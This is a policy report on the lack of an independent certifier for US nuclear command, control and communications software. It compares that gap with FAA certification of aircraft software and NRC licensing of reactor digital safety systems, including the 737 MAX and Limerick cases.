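# The absence of an independent certifier for nuclear command and control software

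## What would independent certification of nuclear command and control software mean?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, computers, links, people and procedures that warns the United States of a nuclear attack and carries a president's orders to the nuclear forces. Its missile warning component uses satellites and radar to detect launches, assesses whether they amount to an attack, and informs national leaders. The military summarizes the network's requirements as "always/never". Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that a president's launch order must always get through, whatever the conditions, and that no weapon may ever fire without one or by accident. Software does much of the work of meeting both requirements.

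Certification is a formal decision, by a body with authority to refuse, that a system meets stated requirements and may enter use. The United States requires certification by an outside agency for some software that could kill many people at once. Software in an airliner must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration, and software in a civil reactor must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Neither agency builds or operates the product. No publicly known body outside the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has the authority to refuse certification of nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) software.

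The claim that this software has no independent certifier can be true even though the Department has its own reviewers check the code. Some of them are well separated from the developers, so much depends on how far that separation goes and which software it covers. An outsider cannot prove the claim completely because, as Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice*, the Department keeps its directives on certifying NC3 systems classified.

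### From a launch to the president and back

*U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) divides command and control into four functions: detecting and characterising an attack, convening the president and senior advisers, sending an authenticated order, and keeping control of surviving forces. The first three might have to fit into half an hour. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and only minutes for some submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons.

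The first sign of a missile launch would probably be heat from the rocket's exhaust, which the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile in mid-flight. Software processes the data before anyone sees it, because the raw signal contains many things that are not missiles. According to Hays, the first ballistic missile warning radars already used automated processing to filter cluttered returns, which was too hard for unaided operators, and the warning satellites of the 1970s matched infrared signatures automatically.

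According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, the system generates an alert by itself when the processed data cross a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. They add that in US practice an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. Hays also describes a two-sensor requirement, but a looser one. The usual name for the rule, "dual phenomenology", does not appear in unclassified government documents, and the public guidance he quotes says only that two sources using different physical principles "help clarify the operational situation". He also thinks that SBIRS indications alone might be sufficient to wake the president. These accounts suggest that commanders want two kinds of sensor to agree before they believe an attack is happening, but that one kind may be enough to prompt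 initial action.

Alerts and tracks flow into Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment (ITW/AA), whose algorithms merge the feeds and characterise the threat. Other programs calculate each weapon's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, and compare the tracks with intelligence databases. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces, set out the purpose of ITW/AA in a 2011 instruction. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* summarises that purpose as timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous warning. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, but "unambiguous" remains a demanding requirement for software, which would fail it by either missing a launch or reporting a false one.

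People take over at this point, but they rely on the software's output. During the Cold War, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian body, assessed possible attacks while a separate command held the bombers and missiles, partly to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. Hays describes an escalating series of scripted conferences over secure lines. The first conferences assess the early data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the Secretary of Defense, STRATCOM and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. To order a strike, the president would confirm his identity with codes from a card kept on or near him and choose from prepared options carried by a military aide.

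The Pentagon centre and STRATCOM then turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. Saltini and colleagues report that pre-programmed software composes it once a human has decided. The message goes out to crews at the same time by radio, by satellite, and by very-low-frequency signals that Navy E-6B aircraft send to submerged submarines. Crews check it against sealed codes, two people must act together, and on most weapons an electronic lock prevents arming without authorised commands. Faulty launch software poses a different kind of risk from faulty warning software, which misinforms a president. Launch software could block a real order or, at worst, imitate one, a danger for which the Air Force has its own verification rules.

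### Where machine learning comes in

Whether the chain already contains artificial intelligence depends on the definition. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) reports the conclusions of a February 2025 workshop whose participants used a broad definition, counting rule-based programs as "classic AI". By that definition, they found that US early warning already uses AI to combine data from several command centres. They thought the government was probably exploring machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples, but could not tell whether it was considering generative models like ChatGPT.

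Seven months later, Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. This appears to contradict the workshop, but his examples (computer vision, language models, autonomous agents) suggest that he means learned models, which would resolve most of the conflict. None of these writers documents a learned model being used in operational missile warning.

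Intentions are easier to document. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions, with a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI-driven algorithms for picking missile trajectories out of clutter. Saltini and colleagues go further and call it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is being integrated, with sensor fusion and threat confirmation among the main uses. They acknowledge that parts of their account are inference. The agreements they cite between AI companies and the nuclear weapons laboratories are also thin evidence about warning software, because they concern research and model evaluation. Hays finds no explicit US policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points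 of NC3.

Whether software follows written rules or learns from data matters a great deal to whoever has to approve it. A reviewer can read a threshold in a rule and ask why it has that value, but a learned model consists of a mass of numerical weights. The reviewer must instead judge its training data and the breadth of its tests, and there is no record of a real large-scale missile attack to test it against. The workshop's participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for assessing AI in NC3. Hays adds that, even without AI, the Department is rapidly fielding large constellations of smaller satellites that may contribute to NC3 but have no NC3 certification, and that this is outpacing efforts to settle how to certify them.

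### Who owns and runs NC3

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that NC3 consists of 250 systems spread across the armed services, the combatant commands and other parts of the Department. The Air Force alone owns more than 100, according to Shanahan. The Space Force is responsible for the main warning satellites and early warning radars, and Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman are building its next generation of satellites. The Missile Defense Agency and the Space Development Agency are adding tracking satellites, and the Navy flies the E-6B. NORAD and STRATCOM use what these systems produce. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, shares responsibility for the safety and control of the weapons themselves. The Pentagon's inspector general provides internal oversight, while Congress and its investigative arm, the Government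 Accountability Office, provide external oversight. Since 2018 the commander of STRATCOM has been responsible for the health of the whole enterprise, but Cortino and Murphy think this only partly solved the problems caused by divided responsibilities. The commander is also the most important user of the missile warning systems he is responsible for, so he has a strong interest in finding faults and almost as strong an interest in getting late replacements delivered.

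### Checking, approving and accepting

Arguments about NC3 oversight go wrong when people use "tested", "verified" and "certified" interchangeably. Suppose a contractor writes new software to help an early warning radar tell warheads from debris.

Developer testing comes first. The contractor's engineers replay recorded tracks through the program and fix what fails. They know the code best, but if they have misunderstood the requirement, their tests will probably repeat the mistake.

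In independent verification, an organisation that did not write the code examines it. That organisation might build its own simulated attack, run the program against it, and report that two closely spaced warheads show up as one. It provides evidence but cannot approve or forbid anything.

Certification is a decision based on such evidence. An official who has the power to refuse must sign a statement that the radar software meets its requirements and may be used, much as the FAA must approve a new airliner design before it carries passengers. NC3 has certification in this sense, and STRATCOM certifies warning sensors. Hays lists SBIRS, the main protected communications satellites and the nuclear detonation detectors as certified, and describes a rigorous process meant to keep any ambiguity, error or vulnerability out of the command chain. The rules are secret, so outsiders can't easily check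 that description.

The command that will use the system decides whether to grant operational acceptance. Its crews might run the new radar software alongside the old for a month before relying on it. The command's decision can differ from the certifier's. It may reject a certified program because the displays confuse tired operators, or push to accept an imperfect one because the old equipment is failing.

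Some oversight begins only after a system is in service. In August 2024, for example, the Department's inspector general released an unclassified summary of an evaluation of how the Space Force sustains the engineering of its early warning radars. Such evaluations can embarrass an organisation into making repairs, but they come too late to stop a defective release from going into use.

### Three forms of independence and five questions

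"Independent" needs the same care. Engineers usually separate technical, managerial and financial independence, and a reviewer can have one without the others.

Technical independence means that the reviewer uses its own people and methods. A team that borrows the developer's simulator is not technically independent, however honest it is, because an error in the simulator will hide the same fault from both. Managerial independence means that the reviewer has a separate chain of command and is free to choose what to examine and when to report. It fails when developer and reviewer both answer to a programme manager whose career depends on a delivery date. Financial independence means that the reviewer has a budget the developer's organisation cannot cut. Without it, that organisation can easily cut the review to save money when a project overspends.

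All three kinds of independence can exist to a useful degree inside one department, so an internal certifier is not necessarily captive. Formal separation does not guarantee them, since civil regulators delegate some findings to employees of the manufacturers they regulate. But managerial independence inside the Department of Defense is limited, because every chain of command there ends with the Secretary of Defense, who is responsible for both the safety of the system and its delivery.

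A reviewer could have all three forms of independence and still be useless if it could not see the code or could not withhold approval. Five questions are enough to assess any certifier, whether it is a civil regulator, a military reviewer or a proposed body.

1. Who appoints it? A programme office that picks its own examiner can pick a gentle one, and can replace one that causes trouble.

2. Who pays it? The size of the budget matters less than who can reduce it, and whether they can do so after an unwelcome finding.

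3. What may it see? A certifier needs the source code, the record of failed tests and the threat data behind the requirements. In NC3 most of this is likely to be secret. If the programme office also controls the examiner's access, the examiner sees what that office chooses to show.

4. Can it refuse approval? When the FAA refuses, an aircraft stays on the ground and passengers take another. Missile warning has no equivalent of the ground. Saltini and colleagues point out that modernisation has to proceed with zero downtime, so refusing the new software means leaving the old software on watch, with whatever faults it has. A certifier would have to compare the two, and would come under heavy pressure to approve.

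5. To whom does it report? A finding that goes only to the programme manager may stop there. One that also reaches the Secretary, the president or a committee of Congress is harder to bury, and it can travel that far without becoming public.

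## How does the FAA certify aircraft software, and how independent is it?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) evaluates the software in flight computers as part of an aircraft's design and does not certify it separately. If the FAA approves the design, it issues a type certificate. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. People who argue about Boeing "certifying its own planes" often confuse the two certificates.

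### From application to type certificate

The procedure follows Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, published in the eCFR as *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. After a manufacturer applies, it and the FAA settle the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. By default these are the airworthiness standards in force on the day of the application, so the requirements change little during the review. The FAA adds special conditions where a feature is too new for the existing rules. It can also accept a different safeguard as equally safe when a design doesn't strictly comply with a rule. FAA staff and the manufacturer record their positions on unresolved questions in an issue paper. A manufacturer that modifies an old design can ask for an amended certificate instead of a new one, and many of the old rules then still apply to the parts it leaves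 unchanged.

Next the manufacturer has to show that it complies. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2022), the agency's manual for type certification, splits this phase into generating data, substantiating compliance and finding compliance. The manufacturer does nearly all of the first two. It chooses a test, an analysis or an inspection for each requirement, carries it out and writes it up. Before the official flight tests, it must show that the structure complies, that it has finished the ground tests, and that the test aircraft matches the design. It must also submit a report of its own flight tests, signed by its test pilot if the aircraft is large. It then flies any further tests the FAA thinks necessary. Federal law, as reproduced on the reference site CustomsMobile, also requires the applicant to certify that its submitted design data demonstrate compliance.

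The FAA itself must find that the design meets the rules and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its intended use, so it can refuse a design that satisfies every written requirement. But it judges the manufacturer's case rather than building its own. *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification*, from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), puts full legal responsibility for compliance on the applicant.

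A type certificate stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. Revocation is drastic, so the agency usually orders a repair or grounds the aircraft until the manufacturer has made one. The FAA also rarely rejects a new application outright. It asks for more analysis or a design change, and the manufacturer waits. The long delays to aircraft from Boeing, its largest applicant, show that the agency has the power to refuse. The 737 MAX 7 waited more than eight years before its approval in August 2026, and the larger 777X is over five years behind its original schedule, according to Ryan (2026), in *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*.

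The FAA is also well separated, at least on paper, from the companies it judges. Congress sets its budget, and the president nominates its administrator, who reports to the Secretary of Transportation. None of them is responsible for delivering aircraft, though they may want American manufacturers to do so. On 30 September 2026 the Secretary, Sean Duffy, called for faster certification and warned that the United States could fall behind China. Three months earlier the FAA had proposed writing its most frequently granted exemptions and special conditions into the regulations, a change it expects to cut costs and delay without reducing safety. Congress is also pushing for faster certification of air taxis. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill with support from both parties that would make the agency publish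 a plan for improving its issue papers. This pressure from above is milder than the pressure inside the Department of Defense, where the top official is also the customer.

### How DO-178C works

The FAA's rules for aircraft systems contain little about code. They require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual way of showing that software meets this requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses it too. Under its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who chooses the standard should satisfy every objective for its software's level.

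Before the software work begins, engineers carry out a safety assessment to determine what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst credible outcome sets the level. An objective is something the developer has to demonstrate, such as that the source code agrees with the detailed requirements. The counts below are from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

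| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but the developer must meet twelve more of them with independence. The testing requirements are also stricter. Suppose a program should raise an alarm only if a heat sensor and a radar both report a missile, but a programmer has typed "or" in place of "and". At level C the tests must run every statement in the code, and a single test with both sensors reporting would do that. At level B the tests must also produce both outcomes of the decision, so the team might add a test in which neither sensor reports. The faulty program passes both tests. At level A the team must show that each sensor can change the outcome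 by itself, which requires a test in which only the heat sensor reports a missile. The faulty program raises the alarm in that test, and the team finds the mistake.

In DO-178C, "independence" means that someone other than the author of an item verifies it. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, another toolmaker's paper, goes through the objectives that require this. The verifier can be a colleague who sits next to the author. Quality assurance staff need enough authority to get problems corrected, but they too can work for the developer. DO-178C therefore provides some technical independence but, by itself, almost no managerial or financial independence, which has to come from the FAA.

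FAA engineers, or people acting for them, typically review the software at four points, which the industry calls stages of involvement. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* places the first at the planning milestone. Reviewers read the plans for development, testing, version control and quality assurance and check whether following them would meet every objective. At the second stage, with development well under way, they trace some requirements to the code and some code back to the requirements, since code that no requirement explains is a bad sign. At the third stage they examine how the team derived the tests, what the tests didn't cover, and what happened after a failure. At the fourth they compare the final build with its records and review the known faults that the developer wants to leave in.

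Reviewers check samples of the work throughout, and they examine critical software or an inexperienced supplier more closely. Other people set the hazard level and write the system requirements before the software review begins. DO-178C gives good assurance that code meets its requirements, but much less that those requirements are sensible. Other standards cover how hazard levels and requirements are set, and that work went badly wrong on the 737 MAX.

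### Company employees who act for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate some of its findings to qualified private people. Some are individual designees, often consultants or engineers at a manufacturer, who approve particular kinds of data. The larger arrangement is the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company sets up a unit of its own staff to act for the agency. Boeing's ordinary engineers supply data to the ODA unit, whose members decide whether the data comply. The FAA (2026), in a July announcement on Boeing's certificates, calls the unit an independent group within the company, though Boeing employs and pays its members.

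The main argument for delegation is that the FAA lacks the staff and specialist knowledge to do all the work itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that favours delegation, puts Boeing's engineers at 40,000 to 45,000 and the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400, fewer than 100 of whom have historically worked directly on Boeing. These are a blogger's round figures, but nobody disputes that the gap is large. Without designees, the FAA would need far more staff or far more time, and it would have to hire specialists from the companies it regulates. Delegating routine findings also frees the agency's engineers to work on whatever is new in a design.

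That last argument holds only if the FAA learns what is new. A designee who reports a problem has to act against the interest of the company that pays him, and an agency that has delegated a subject may not know which questions to ask about it.

### What went wrong on the 737 MAX

Boeing built the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to a 1960s design. The engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. A false reading triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

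Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they had not known. By then the FAA had delegated much of the remaining certification work to Boeing, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS, which the pilots' manuals left out. Prosecutors tried only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

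Boeing assumed in its hazard assessment that a crew would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds. The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew of that result, and none passed it on. A catastrophic rating would have changed the design, because the rules prohibit designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. With a lower rating, relying on one sensor looked acceptable. More DO-178C testing would probably not have helped, because the code did roughly what Boeing had specified.

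An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had reached a related conclusion in October 2019. It found that Boeing had spread its information about MCAS across separate documents and FAA groups, so nobody at the agency assessed it as one complete function. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. It thought FAA staff would probably have asked for an issue paper if they had known the details. The House committee was harsher and blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight. The reviews support a fairly specific criticism of delegation, which is that the FAA could have refused approval at any time but lacked the information that would have given it a reason to.

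The FAA was also slow to use its emergency powers. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other large aviation regulators had already done so. It kept the plane grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, but did not revoke the type certificate.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about a design, including any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve each person a company appoints to its ODA unit, and it must review the assumptions behind a critical design feature before delegating findings about that feature. The Act also bans interference with unit members and gives them advisers inside the FAA. These provisions give the FAA more control over appointments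 and more information about designs, but manufacturers still pay the unit members.

### Delegation to Boeing in 2025 and 2026

Unit members continued to face undue pressure after the new law, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. The letter cites reports from the inspector general, from an expert panel that the law created, and from the committee's own work with whistleblowers. The inspector general had recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before it regained any delegation it had lost. The FAA agreed to set them by 30 September 2025.

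Boeing lost the authority to issue final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 after production defects. FAA officials tried to give it back in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the officials had used no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were rising, and that they had based the 787 decision on three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the plan stalled.

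The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's wider ODA for three years from June 2025. On 29 September 2025, one day before its deadline for the criteria, it let Boeing issue some certificates again, with company and agency inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch critical assembly stages and check that employees could report problems without fear. In July 2026 it returned the task entirely to Boeing, saying that eight months of alternating weeks had produced comparable findings about quality.

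Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing staff was a reasonable experiment, and it gave much better evidence than three inspections. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and Boeing's staff knew throughout that the agency was comparing them with its own people. The result also concerns how well inspectors check finished aircraft, so it is weak evidence of whether company engineers would report a dangerous assumption in a new design. Airways points out that the decision does not mean Boeing is certifying the type designs.

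The FAA appears to have kept more of the work of certifying designs. When it approved the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The FAA approved the MAX 10, the longest version, on 20 October 2026 after what OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) describes as extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. This is the agency's own account of its diligence, but the long delays make it believable.

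### Machine learning

The FAA's main statement on learned software is its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024. The agency wants to keep its existing rules. A system that contains a neural network would still have to perform its intended function, and engineers would still assign it a level according to the harm it could do. But reviewers normally trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and no single weight in a trained network corresponds to a particular requirement. The FAA therefore concludes that its existing software guidance is inadequate for such systems.

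The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A manufacturer can test a frozen model as a fixed version and retest it after each update. A model that keeps changing has no fixed version to approve, and the FAA treats this as a problem for long-term research. Even with frozen models, it wants to start with functions whose failure would be minor, or with small drones, before moving to higher-risk uses.

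The FAA and NASA are studying an approach that replaces the long list of objectives with three properties. The developer would argue that the intended behaviour is the right one (intent), that the system behaves that way (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). The FAA regards innocuity as the largest challenge. A network trained to find runways may find every runway in the test set and still mistake a wet motorway for one, and nobody can list in advance all the mistakes of this kind it might make. Another approach lets conventional software monitor the network and take over when the output leaves safe limits. The FAA asks why, if the backup can guarantee safe behaviour, it should not be the main system.

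Progress has been slower than planned. The roadmap scheduled two draft policies for the end of 2024 and a first paper on particular uses for early 2026, but set no date for full advisory circulars. On 28 September 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, though the agency may have issued and closed some earlier. For now, companies negotiate their own terms with the FAA through issue papers. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning still states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ended in 2024, calls for new standards and certification processes. Europe seems to be moving faster towards formal rules. *EASA Prepares for More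 AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European regulator is preparing requirements for particular areas of aviation.

The United States and Europe are both waiting for a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry bodies whose committee has worked on the subject since 2019. The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides from August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, now due on 31 December. A companion paper on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, is due in mid-2027.

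The first edition will also be limited to frozen models that learned from labelled examples, according to a glossary from The Air Current, and to level C and below, according to the committee's slides. Software that could give a false warning of nuclear attack, or miss a real one, would clearly belong at level A. Civil aviation has no agreed general method for certifying a learned model at that level, so the military could not borrow one.

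### Where the FAA's authority stops

The FAA is responsible for civil aircraft. The Air Force, Navy and Army certify the airworthiness of their own aircraft under a Department of Defense policy and a shared military handbook of criteria. In the Air Force, the technical authority is an engineering official at the Life Cycle Management Center, whose programme offices also buy aircraft. That official can be separate from any one programme but still work for the organisation that has to deliver it. Britain gives the job to the Military Aviation Authority, a dedicated regulator within its defence ministry. The regulator's notices, such as *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), now cover AI.

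Civil and military approval overlap. The FAA certified the modified Boeing 767 from which the Air Force's KC-46 tanker derives, and military contractors often follow DO-178C. But each military service decides whether its own aircraft may fly, and it can accept risks that the FAA would not allow with paying passengers on board. That is sometimes reasonable, because combat aircraft have to do things that airliners don't.

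The same division applies to nuclear command aircraft. The Navy approves the airworthiness of its own E-6B, which relays launch orders to submarines, although the airframe is derived from the Boeing 707. Airworthiness approval covers only flight safety, whoever grants it, and a message system can fail without endangering the flight. The ground computers that process missile warnings are not aircraft, so even the services' airworthiness rules do not cover them.

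## How does the NRC license reactor software, and how independent is it?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and each licence covers the software that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. A company that wants to replace that software usually has to ask the NRC to amend the licence. Congress created the NRC as a separate agency in 1974 so that one organisation would not both promote nuclear power and judge its safety.

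### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the country's nuclear weapons. After 1954 it also developed reactors for private industry and licensed the companies that ran them. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a Senate committee's report on the bill to end this arrangement, cited growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating the industry and developing technology for it (Senate Committee on Government Operations, 1974).

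The committee noted that in 1969 the AEC had $239 million for developing and regulating civilian reactors, of which regulation got $9 million, or under 4%. Regulation's share had grown to 14% by 1974, but the committee still called the regulatory side "weak and undernourished". It also noted that the commissioners left nearly all regulation to a subordinate because developing new technology took up their time. The development side also managed the research on reactor safety, so the regulators relied on evidence from the people whose work they were judging.

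The committee wanted a commission that only regulated, with Senate-confirmed members from both parties and its own research staff. President Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC began work on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy. A new research agency took over the AEC's development work and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

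That research agency also took over the weapons work. Congress had separated promotion from regulation for power stations, but it did not do so for weapons. The committee noted that the new regulator would have no licensing jurisdiction over the agency's noncommercial nuclear activities. It expected one of the agency's assistant administrators to check the safety of those activities, including the protection of material and facilities in the weapons programme. He would report to the administrator who ran the programmes he was checking.

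### How the NRC reviews a digital safety system

A plant's owner can make some changes without the NRC's prior approval if its own evaluation shows they meet criteria in the NRC's regulations. Owners have installed limited digital upgrades this way. Replacing a whole protection system is too big a change for this route, so the owner applies to the NRC for a licence amendment. The NRC publishes a notice of the application, and people whose interests the change could affect can ask for a hearing.

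The NRC's quality rules require someone other than the original designers to check a safety-related design. Its software guidance goes further, endorsing standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) as an acceptable way to meet those rules. IEEE 1012 describes how to verify software, and IEEE 7-4.3.2 calls for verifiers with technical, managerial and financial independence. The verifiers may still work for the company that wrote the code, but they are considerably more separate from its developers than DO-178C requires for aircraft software.

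The NRC's greatest worry about software is common-cause failure, a danger that independent checking does not remove. A protection system typically has four channels, each with its own sensors and processors, so that one broken part cannot disable it. If all four run the same program, however, a hidden mistake can make them fail together. Since 1993 the NRC has expected applicants to show that the plant could survive such a failure, usually with the help of equipment that works differently. In 2023 it began to accept arguments based on estimated risk as well.

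NRC engineers then review the application, reading the design documents and sending the applicant written questions. They also audit records that the applicant hasn't formally submitted. Like the FAA's engineers, they mostly judge the applicant's evidence. To approve the change, they must find reasonable assurance that the plant can operate without endangering the public.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts required by law since 1957, can provide a second opinion. It must review applications to build or operate a power reactor, and the Commission can also refer licence amendments to it. The panel publishes its advice but cannot block a licence. After approval, NRC inspectors can examine the installation and the supplier's work. The agency also has resident inspectors at every operating plant.

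### The Limerick upgrade

The best recent example is Limerick, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. Its owner, Constellation, applied on 26 September 2022 to replace six analogue safety systems with one digital system from Westinghouse. These systems shut down the reactor, seal off the containment and start emergency cooling. The NRC says Limerick is the first operating plant it has authorised to replace multiple analogue safety systems with a single digital one. Constellation (2026) puts the cost at $167 million.

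The Department of Energy supported the Limerick instrumentation and control upgrade through a programme to keep existing reactors running, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC OKs I&C upgrade for Limerick*. The department promoted the upgrade and the NRC decided whether it was safe, which is roughly the division of roles Congress intended in 1974.

The NRC accepted the application for review in December 2022. NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), which contains the approval and the staff's safety evaluation, lists 30 supplements to the application. One replaced the entire original because Constellation had mistakenly put proprietary information in the public part. The staff asked Constellation at least 41 numbered questions and discussed the application with the company at a public meeting in November 2024.

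The new system normally acts when two of its four channels agree. To address common-cause failure, Constellation assumed that the main Westinghouse software had failed completely and worked through the accidents in the plant's safety analysis. For each one, it had to show that other equipment or the operators could keep the radiation release within a set limit and the reactor's pressure boundary intact. The release limit for the more likely mishaps was a tenth of the limit for serious accidents. Some events did not require the failed system. Where operators were needed, they would have at least ten minutes before they had to act, and the emergency shutdown buttons bypass the software.

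Constellation also analysed ten cases in which the software took an unwanted action, such as starting emergency cooling without cause. A reactor, unlike a missile warning system, can usually be put into a safer state. At Limerick, for example, a timer shuts the reactor down if certain processors fail to respond in time.

The hardest problem was that Constellation planned a backup protection system on a different digital platform, but both systems would send their commands to pumps and valves through the same type of module. The module contains a programmable logic chip and decides which command takes priority. If a hidden design fault disabled all these modules, operators could not start emergency cooling from the control room through either system.

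Constellation called the module simple and argued that it had no hidden design defect. Its case rested on these tests and analyses:

- a 2015 simulation that exercised every branch of the chip's logic
- a 2025 simulation that tried every combination of inputs
- a mathematical check that the circuit matched the logic in the simulations
- tests of the finished module and of the complete protection system
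- an analysis of how each component on the module could fail

The staff rejected the description of the module as simple. They counted its functions, internal states and lines of code and reviewed it as a complex device. NRC guidance for such chips says that simulation is not enough, and that engineers should also test the finished board with inputs it should never receive in normal operation. The staff also considered how operators would use independent displays and controls, and their knowledge of the plant, to cope if the modules failed.

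The NRC approved the upgrade on 2 January 2026, more than three years after the application. Constellation must finish testing critical hardware against earthquakes, harsh conditions and electromagnetic interference before it restarts Unit 1 with the new system. The NRC also let continuous self-testing replace several periodic manual tests. The agency corrected the amendments in February. In July, Constellation filed a *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications* (2026) to restore the option of calculating some repair deadlines from estimated risk, which the upgrade had removed. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* reports that the company will install the system in phases.

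This is good evidence that NRC staff can find the weak point in a design and keep questioning it. Constellation was still defending the module in September 2025, three years after it applied. The review is weaker evidence about the quality of the code, because the staff relied on Constellation to check that Westinghouse had traced each requirement through to the software and its tests. The NRC's newer review process also allows approval before the supplier has finished all of that work.

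The NRC wrote one version of its evaluation with the proprietary details and published another with those passages blanked out, so an outsider can follow the dispute about the module without learning exactly what is inside it.

### Pressure on the NRC since 2025

On paper the NRC is more independent than the FAA. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. By law the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress sets the NRC's budget, and industry fees repay most of it, but a company cannot reduce the budget by withholding its fees. The NRC also uses its power to refuse applications, as it did in January 2022, when it denied the start-up Oklo's application to build a small reactor in Idaho because the company had not supplied enough information.

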